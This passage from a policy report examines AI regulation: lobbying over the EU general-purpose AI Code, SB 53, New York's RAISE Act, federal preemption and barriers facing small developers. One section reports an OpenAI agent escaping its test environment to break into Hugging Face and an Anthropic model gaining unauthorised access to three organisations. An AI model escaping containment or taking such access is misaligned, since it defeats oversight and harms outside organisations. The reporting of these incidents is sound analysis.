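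The final code kept other copyright duties. A company that signs the chapter must obey website owners' machine-readable refusals when it collects data and must not get around paywalls. The campaigners also complained that the third draft had replaced a ban on uses that infringe copyright with a duty to make reasonable efforts against infringing output. The final text requires signatories to use technical safeguards against such output and to ban infringing uses in their terms, so the drafters restored the ban if the campaigners described the third draft correctly.

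### Did the lobbying cause the changes?

Lobbying probably contributed to the copyright changes, given their timing and wording. Companies had special access to the drafters, told them what they wanted, and got something close to it in the next draft. The case on discrimination is similar, but it rests on papers that only the campaigners have described, because neither paper in the German register mentions discrimination.

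The US government also put pressure on the Commission. Its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the Code, and Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation at the Paris summit in February 2025. The Commission was also pursuing its own programme of lighter regulation. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised at the summit that the Code would add no extra burden. She made the promise a week after Meta and Google had criticised the draft, so the Commission's own policy may partly reflect what companies had told it. But a Commission that wanted to appear friendly to business might have softened the text without pressure from them.

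The companies also had leverage because the Code was voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. One civil-society representative told the campaigners that the Code would be "a joke" unless the big companies signed, and that the drafters therefore had to offer them enough to do so. Nemitz and Oueslati think the Commission took this threat too seriously. The Commission could have made the Code generally valid without any company's consent, and a company that stayed out would have faced the expense of proving that its own methods were equally good.

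They also warn against taking complaints about unworkable rules literally. Google once said it could not handle requests under Europe's right to be forgotten, but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year in response to them. Google eventually signed the Code, which could mean that its objections were a bargaining position or that the changes had satisfied it.

The loss of dataset checks is the change that looks most like regulatory capture when measured against the AI Act. The Act requires every provider to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and a company can't be confident that it complies if it doesn't know what is in its data. But the final Code still sets a higher standard than companies had to meet before it existed, so this would be weak capture at most.

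### The Frontier Model Forum's part

The campaigners' investigation names companies and BusinessEurope, a general employers' association that told the Swedish government copyright was the "make or break" chapter. It doesn't mention the Frontier Model Forum, and the Forum lists no submission to the EU. This is some evidence that the Forum stayed out of the argument over the text, but not proof, because the campaigners were investigating big companies and nobody published a full list of the individuals who took part.

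The disputed subjects also concerned companies and general trade associations more than the forum. One AI governance specialist said that the industry resisted far more strongly on copyright, which is outside the forum's mandate, than on external evaluation. The forum's members disagreed about whether to accept the final code, so it would have had trouble taking a common position. The forum could still have influenced the safety chapter indirectly, by helping its members write the frameworks that the drafters used as models.

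### How much came from voluntary practice

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft's safety and security measures with what companies were already promising. The study, published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, covered safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents from more than a dozen companies, including all six members of the forum. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures in the draft's sixteen safety commitments.

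Most of the chapter therefore had a precedent in the industry, which weakens the complaint that its drafters had invented impractical rules and means that voluntary practice helped prepare the law. But a passage in a company's document may be much weaker than the measure it resembles, and the researchers did not judge whether any company would comply. SaferAI's low scores for the same kinds of document suggest that many companies would have had to do more.

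The Code could also have influenced the companies, because two drafts were already public when many of them published their first frameworks in February 2025. Comparing each measure only with documents published before the first draft would show more clearly what the drafters took from the industry.

The Code goes beyond common practice most clearly on external evaluation. The first lobby paper objected that the draft went far past the "still-evolving norms" of giving selected assessors access under strict conditions. That description of company practice was fair, and the Future of Life Institute still found almost no independent reviews in July 2026. If the Commission enforces this part, the Code could raise minimum safety standards, which copying the industry's existing practices would not do.

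### Who signed

The day after the Code was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Google and OpenAI then signed, and Meta refused. Nemitz and Oueslati date Meta's refusal to February 2025, months before the text was final.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are all the forum's members except Meta, as well as Cohere, IBM and Mistral. Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework but never did. By signing the Code, it accepted a similar duty, overseen by a regulator, for any model advanced enough to fall under the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer has signed.

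xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Its choice fits the view that copyright was the harder part for companies to accept, since xAI has one of the weaker records on safety and still agreed to that chapter.

Signing also gives companies continued access to the Commission. The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code consistently. Discussions like these will determine what many of the Code's important terms mean in practice, such as what counts as an adequate search for evaluators. The Commission publishes the taskforce's rules and membership, but campaigners would also need its minutes to know whether companies are still shaping the Code.

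### Enforcement since August 2026

Technology companies and their customers pressed the Commission in 2025 to delay enforcing the Act, but it refused at the time, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The AI Office could not enforce the duties for the first year after they took effect. According to a Commission explanation of the timetable, most relevant providers were implementing the Code, and officials held technical discussions with them about improving their practices.

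The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expected companies to have their documents ready, and to have either signed the Code or met the aims of its three chapters another way.

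*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links that figure to copyright questions and reports that only some developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety. The Commission asked those developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Its first checks thus covered external evaluation, which lobbyists had tried to soften. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

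If a company doesn't answer a formal request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order a company to take particular measures and, as a last resort, fine it up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole Code, are an early test of it. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies after an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

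The outcome may depend more on the Act than on the Code. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this could put the incidents outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, a developer could follow the Code in full for its released models while the EU had little power over the experiments in which the developer's newest models were escaping.

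## Have voluntary commitments delayed binding law or prepared the way for it?

In the United States, voluntary safety frameworks became the model for binding state laws. Under California's law, and from January 2027 under New York's, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. But each company still decides most of what its framework promises, and legislators dropped several stricter provisions after industry opposed them. There is less evidence that voluntary commitments persuaded anyone to reject a law.

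### The 2023 commitments and SB 1047

The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in July 2023 were written as a stopgap, to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues took effect. Some companies wanted binding rules at the time. OpenAI, for example, openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) from the Washington think tank CSIS.

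A year later, OpenAI opposed the most ambitious state bill, California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have created a state board to oversee them. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, described staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley. But Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

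Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 but did not cite the companies' voluntary commitments as a reason. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules with more evidence behind them.

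Newsom came closest to arguing that voluntary measures made a law unnecessary when he mentioned guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. That guidance was voluntary, and it was probably the draft that the Frontier Model Forum had commented on that same month. But Newsom presented it as a source of evidence for policymakers, not as a substitute for a law.

A veto message is a public justification and may omit some of a governor's motives. Newsom began his by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state's Chamber of Commerce thanked him and said the bill would have put California's position as the global hub of innovation at tremendous risk (CalChamber, 2024). Fear of losing these companies could explain the veto at least as well as trust in their voluntary commitments.

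### The failed moratorium

At one stage in 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill, contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The moratorium would have left voluntary frameworks as the main constraint on frontier developers in the United States, because it included no federal safety standard to replace the state laws. OpenAI and Google had both supported federal preemption that March, but supporting a single national rule does not prove that they wanted a decade without state rules.

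### What SB 53 turned into law

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which came out in June 2025 and emphasised transparency. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, wrote a lighter bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

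California's SB 53 explicitly builds on voluntary practice. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some developers were not reporting enough to protect the public and "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. Legislators thus treated the frameworks as a model for the law and inadequate reporting as a reason to pass it, so in this case voluntary commitments prepared the way for binding law rather than delaying it.

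Companies did not write SB 53 on their own. California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) names three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law while states were debating theirs, and later endorsed SB 53. CSIS was surprised that the proposal contained no security measures, whereas SB 53 requires developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft.

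OpenAI made the clearest attempt to substitute voluntary commitments for state requirements. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, it suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law adopts a small part of this idea. California may let companies follow federal rules or guidance on reporting incidents instead of its own, but only if the federal standards are at least as strict. A company that chooses this option and then fails to meet those standards violates the state law.

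Most of SB 53's duties apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The table shows how the law divides decisions between the state and the company.

| Subject | Legal duty | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
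| Safety framework | Write, publish and follow one | How cautious it is |
| Capability thresholds | Explain how the company sets and tests them | Where to set them |
| Safeguards | Explain how the company applies them | Which ones to use and how strong to make them |
| Outside assessment | Explain the company's approach and disclose how far outsiders were involved | Whether to involve any |
| Release of a new model | Publish a report, including risk assessments, by the time of release | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
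| Changes to the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Whether to weaken it |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Whether to report incidents involving less powerful models |

These duties would have changed some past conduct, such as Google's delay in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the report on or before the day it deploys a new frontier model. The law exempts releases made mainly for evaluation, so a company might still argue that an "experimental" release is exempt.

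The California law's requirement to justify changes addresses the unannounced weakenings that Zhu found. xAI's June 2026 revision of its framework could be an early test of this requirement if the law covers that document. Zhu found no published account of the revision.

SB 53's main weakness is that it penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for having a weak one. The law may therefore discourage firm promises, which create more legal risk than vague ones. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a different document. Anthropic, for instance, has a separate compliance framework for California, so its main policy may not be enforceable in the same way. However, SB 53 does ban materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them.

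The penalties are also small. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the lowest annual revenue at which these duties apply. Legislators added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. A company that did not want outsiders to check its safety claims therefore gave up little when the bill passed.

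SB 53 could also give the Frontier Model Forum's guidance some legal weight. A framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The forum has described some of its members' practices in almost the same terms, so its reports are an obvious source for that consensus. But a developer only has to explain its approach, and the law does not name the forum or require anyone to follow its advice.

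One definition in SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public could already get in a similar form, which resembles the forum's preferred measure of marginal risk. But legislators made the exclusion stricter than they might have by limiting it to information available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can't use it to dismiss a danger merely because a rival's model already provides the same help.

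### How New York's law moved towards California's

New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", whatever their own frameworks permitted. It would also have required them to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their safety tests.

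Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with that of California's SB 53. She then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. Most of the changes made the act more like SB 53.

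| Provision | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releases that create unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No specific coverage | No specific coverage |
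| Protection for whistleblowers | No | No | Yes |
| Regulator can add reporting requirements | No | Yes | No |

Hochul's stated reason was that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This is a fair criticism of the release ban, because a developer could not be sure in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. But courts apply standards of reasonableness in many areas of law, and New York could have defined the term more precisely instead of deleting the ban.

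Industry pressure probably contributed to the changes. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that they followed pressure from technology companies, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules. An earlier draft had also required annual outside audits, which CSIS notes faced fierce opposition. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

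The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. It also requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework on the same ten subjects. One small difference is that New York requires the framework to describe these subjects "in detail".

The amendments strengthened the act in some ways. They lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, who will pay its running costs. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that this office has broad power to make rules, which California's administrators lack. New York could therefore demand more information later without passing another law, if the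 office is willing to use that power.

### A floor or a ceiling

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU Code and with voluntary frameworks. The most demanding bills had failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. Both sides of the debate over industry safety bodies can cite this finding.

Supporters can say that the frameworks gave legislators something workable to require, since companies could hardly call publishing one impossible when twelve of them had done so. The California law also applies to any developer large enough to meet its thresholds, whether or not it belongs to the forum. This improves the minimum safety standard, because nobody could previously penalise a large developer for ignoring its own policy.

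Critics can reply that the industry's existing practice became the most that legislators could pass. The provisions that disappeared would have given outside auditors a say or let a court decide whether a release was too risky. Those that survived mostly require companies to do what leading developers were already doing. The frameworks therefore prepared the way for the law, but companies had largely set its standard themselves.

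Legal requirements can still become stricter. SB 315, which passed in Illinois in 2026, does require outside audits. Illinois legislators knew about the earlier laws, and California's experience with a lighter law may have made a stricter one easier to defend.

### Federal preemption since December 2025

Supporters of preemption tried again after the moratorium failed. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported on 2 December that a coalition of technology companies, backed by the White House's AI chief, had apparently failed to get preemption into a defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the order also directed the Commerce Department to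 withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme, and that the effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

In the meantime, states increasingly regulated AI despite the president's warning, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

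The White House came closer to a mandatory rule in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying a process in which developers would prove such models safe before releasing them. But the order Trump signed in June made government testing voluntary. By then CAISI, which already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, had reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well.

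This is the best federal example of a voluntary arrangement replacing a possible legal duty. The evidence that it prevented one would be stronger if officials had said the companies' cooperation made a duty unnecessary. The administration already opposed most AI regulation, which is enough to explain its choice.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law, arguing that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments" (proposal reproduced in Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The company listed the White House commitments and CAISI's testing agreements among the building blocks. It wanted Congress to adopt the parts common to the California, New York and Illinois laws, add compulsory government testing and annual audits, and then override state laws on the same risks.

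The proposal would have made some of OpenAI's voluntary practices compulsory, which counts against the view that companies cite such practices only to avoid laws. But CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have released its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic published a rival plan that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

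Khan objects mainly to the timing of OpenAI's plan. Congress can override state laws immediately, but many of the tests the federal system would rely on do not exist yet. For example, nobody has agreed on how to measure loss of control. If preemption came first, California's penalties could disappear years before CAISI was ready to replace them.

A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a similar approach that June. The Great American AI Act would have set federal duties for frontier developers and overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good unless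 Congress changed it.

By early December 2026 the state laws were still in place. Unlike the June draft, the three serious bills then before Congress would let states keep stronger rules. Under that approach, a federal law based on the industry's frameworks would raise the minimum standard across the country, whereas one with preemption would also prevent states from requiring more.

### Money on both sides

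The forum's members and their executives are spending money on opposite sides of the fight over AI regulation. OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that aims to discourage AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites a Forbes report of a $150 million lobbying fight over states' right to regulate AI, but that figure doesn't show how much came from forum members.

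In US lobbying disclosures, companies report how much they spend in total on federal lobbying and list the bills they discussed, but they don't have to say how much they spent on each bill or which side they took. A large total therefore can't show that a company pushed for preemption. Public letters and political donations are better evidence of its position.

The split makes it hard to believe that members use the forum to coordinate a campaign against binding rules. Members also disagreed about SB 1047, whether a federal regulator should be able to block a release, and whether to sign the EU Code. Brockman's donation was personal, so it does not prove OpenAI's policy, but the companies' own letters and proposals show much the same division.

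Members could still coordinate where their interests align, such as on antitrust guidance or on what to keep secret about safety tests. But a body that takes positions only when its members agree will tend to avoid the question of binding law. That leaves the debate to members and political groups with more money, while all members, including those that oppose strict rules, benefit from the body's reputation for expertise.

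### Britain

Britain has relied on voluntary commitments since the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In late 2026 its government still put agreement on international principles ahead of a domestic AI bill.

The British case suggests that voluntary commitments do not lead to binding law by themselves. California and the EU based legal duties on the same companies' frameworks because their legislators had decided to regulate. The British case does not prove that the commitments delayed binding law there, since a government may prefer international rules for other reasons, such as fear that developers will go elsewhere.

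### The laws nobody can observe

Whether voluntary commitments delayed binding law depends on which laws would have passed without them. The models of forestalling law depend on the chance that a law would pass without a voluntary programme, which nobody can measure. The leading developers made their White House commitments before California took up SB 1047, so there is no earlier period of lawmaking on frontier models to use as a comparison. Comparing states doesn't help either, because the same companies had made the same promises in all of them.

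Early drafts of a law only partly show what legislators would have done without the companies' voluntary frameworks. The difference between the two versions of New York's RAISE Act shows what the state gave up, but the drafters of the first version had already seen those frameworks, and their "safety and security protocol" was a stricter version of one. Without the frameworks, New York might have passed a harsher law, a clumsier one or none.

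Researchers could still test whether the companies' frameworks reduce legislators' support for a bill. They could show state legislators the same bill with and without a description of the frameworks, as Malhotra and colleagues did with environmental rules. Records from Newsom's and Hochul's negotiations would be more direct evidence, particularly if they showed that a company offered a voluntary measure to get a clause removed.

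## Do these bodies shut out smaller and open-weight developers?

The Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions keep out small developers, who therefore miss the warnings that members share privately and have little influence on the forum's guidance. There is much less evidence that safety rules have pushed anyone out of the market. California and New York exempt smaller companies from most duties in their frontier AI laws, and some of the largest developers opposed rules that were supposed to favour them.

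### How a costly rule can help a company that pays for it

Suppose a law made every AI developer spend $5 million a year on testing. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual sales, but 25% for a start-up with $20 million. The large company might welcome the law, even though it would have to pay too, because the law would burden smaller competitors more.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains in general terms why a company might raise its rivals' costs instead of cutting prices to ruin them. Cutting prices loses money now in the hope of uncertain profits later. Raising rivals' costs soon makes them produce less, so the company can raise its own price or win market share immediately. A mandatory product standard, one of the paper's examples, may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

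In their model, the strategy is profitable if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant company's average cost. If the dominant company keeps its output the same and demand doesn't change, the price rises by c ÷ (1 + d ÷ (s × r)). Here c is the increase in the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, r is their share of the market, and d and s measure how strongly customers' demand and the rivals' supply respond to price. If the rivals have half the market, d is 1 and s is 2, a rule that raises their cost of producing one more unit by $4 raises the price by $2. The dominant company gains if the rule adds less than $2 to its average cost.

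Testing costs work differently, because a developer pays the same amount however many customers it has. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) extended the theory to such costs. Suppose two developers each earn $100 million before fixed costs of $20 million, and either would earn $225 million before fixed costs if it had the market to itself. A rule that raises each company's fixed costs to $100 million leaves both with no profit while they share the market. If one leaves, the other makes $125 million instead of its original $80 million, even though its own costs rose by the same amount. A company that is willing to bear a rule's costs may therefore still have a commercial motive. But the rival will leave only if the costs are large compared with what it earns.

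Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains how such rules win political support. Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported the same laws because closed bars sent them customers. When Yandle reviewed regulations for the US government, he was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he would succeed in removing costly ones. In AI, people worried about catastrophe could be the Baptists and large developers the bootleggers. That would be a good reason to check who has to follow a safety rule, though it would not make the rule wrong.

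### The case against the leading developers

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2023 that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". According to OODA Loop, he thought they were stoking fears of human extinction to bring about strict regulation.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge that October against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported his fear that "a small number of companies will control AI". The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) reported that he also worried talk of doomsday was helping people who wanted to ban open-source research. Meta released open-weight models, so it too had a commercial interest in this argument. It joined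 the Frontier Model Forum seven months later.

Investors in start-ups have made similar arguments. In a statement to the US Senate, the venture capitalist Martin Casado defended open source, which he said creates competition, and asked for decisions based on data instead of "speculative fears". Marc Andreessen went further and said that officials had told his side not to fund AI start-ups, because two or three big companies would work closely with the government and be protected from competition. Chicago Booth's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* quotes this account, part of which Andreessen described as a paraphrase. Even if the account is accurate, it describes what officials wanted and doesn't show that AI companies asked for this protection.

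In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused one company, Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and of causing a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

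A week later, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that California's SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. The exemption is the better argument, because a start-up that trains a competing model may not benefit Anthropic the way a paying customer does.

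Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 and said that a federal regulator would create a queue of models awaiting approval. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing. Kahn compared AI to restaurants, noting that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 of them even though large chains probably find it easier to follow food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training a frontier model.

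### Which companies the laws cover

| Rule | Computation used in training | Annual revenue | A start-up with $20 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million for most duties | Exempt from most duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million for most duties | Exempt from most duties |
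| EU AI Act, duties on systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | No minimum | Covered if it trains such a model |

Before SB 53 passed, the newsletter Last Week in AI named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies the bill would cover. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the federal draft of June 2026 also defined large developers by a $500 million revenue threshold. A hypothetical $5 million in testing costs would take at most 1% of revenue at a company just above that threshold, compared with 25% at a company with $20 million in revenue.

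These thresholds mostly reverse the effect that critics describe, because large companies bear the compliance costs and their small rivals are exempt. But the exemption also weakens the safety rules, because a start-up with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue escapes most of California's duties, however capable its models are.

Start-ups dispute that the thresholds protect them, according to Lawfare. Large developers could pass some duties on to customers through their contracts, or stop releasing the open-weight models that start-ups build on. The case that thresholds protect start-ups is also weaker in the EU, where the threshold for systemic risk ignores revenue and more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper.

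Published estimates of compliance costs are more useful for ordinary AI products than for frontier models. A 2021 study for the European Commission, which CEPS helped to write, estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up for the AI Act's high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. For a company with €20 million in annual revenue, that would be 1% to 1.7% of revenue. This is a real burden for a small business, but the figure is little help in estimating the cost of testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

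The critics also have to explain why so few large companies wanted these laws. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53. OpenAI urged Governor Newsom not to pass regulations that might drive start-ups out of California, according to AI News, although SB 53 was aimed at companies far larger than most start-ups. Meta refused to sign the EU Code.

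Opposition from some large companies doesn't rule out a commercial motive in others. Anthropic already had a detailed safety framework, so a law requiring one would create less work for it than for xAI. But any such advantage would be tiny for companies that spend billions on computing. The charge of commercial motive was stronger in 2023, when OpenAI was advocating licences for powerful models. A start-up that needs a licence can't sell its model until an official agrees, which is a much bigger obstacle than publishing a safety framework.

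For open-weight developers, the kind of safeguard a standard requires may matter more than what it costs. A company that runs its own model can monitor users and block dangerous requests, but it can't do either for copies that people download and run themselves. A standard that required continuous monitoring would therefore exclude open-weight models even if compliance cost nothing. Such a standard would have a real safety purpose, because users can cheaply undo a downloaded model's training to refuse harmful requests. A narrower rule could require monitoring only for models that pass a threshold of dangerous capability, which would still allow weaker open-weight models.

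### Membership and standards

A developer outside the forum can still help write public standards, and one involved in neither can still sell its models, so exclusion from the forum is not evidence of exclusion from the market.

The Frontier Model Forum excludes smaller developers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that no start-ups or smaller companies are members. The Forum says it defined frontier models more broadly than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute, but members must be able to build or deploy such models at scale. They must also show that they support outside evaluations and independent research on AI's effects on society.

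The cost of membership would deter many small companies anyway. If the fee is about $500,000 a year, as the forum's revenue suggests, a company with $20 million in annual revenue would spend 2.5% of it on membership each year for at least three years. The conditions do not exclude open-weight developers as such, since Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. xAI's absence does not prove that the forum rejected it, because the company may never have applied.

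Outsiders can read the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, but they miss the warnings that members share under their 2025 agreement. The gap may harm safety more than competition, because a small developer that doesn't hear about a jailbreak can't fix it. The forum says it wants its sharing to support the wider industry over time. It could start by sending urgent warnings to non-members without admitting them to its other discussions.

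Smaller developers have more access to public standards, such as the frontier AI framework that INCITS is writing. But drafting takes months of skilled staff time, and a start-up may not be able to spare anyone. If the body described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) eventually writes standards for others, those three companies would start with a large advantage.

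A standard shuts developers out of a market only if customers, insurers or governments require it, and it isn't clear that any of them require the forum's guidance. Better evidence of exclusion would be a small developer losing a government contract because it didn't follow the forum's methods, or companies near a legal threshold releasing fewer open-weight models while similar companies elsewhere kept releasing them.

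### What competition law allows

American antitrust law generally lets competitors agree on technical standards if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, but not as a pretext for shutting out a rival. The Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, and wanted a private association to approve it in a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

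The steel companies had followed the association's voting rules, but the Court held that following them did not protect Allied Tube from antitrust liability for the damage the code did in the market. Companies with a financial interest had used a private safety standard against a competitor. An AI standards body could face a similar claim if its members voted for a requirement that only closed models could meet and customers then refused to buy anything else. The claim would be harder to win if there were good evidence that the requirement prevented misuse and if open-weight developers had a fair say in the process.

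The law gives rivals much less protection from lobbying. Companies can usually join together to ask legislators for a law that hurts a competitor, because antitrust law exempts genuine petitions to government. A small developer might therefore be able to sue over a rigged private standard but not over a statute with the same requirement.

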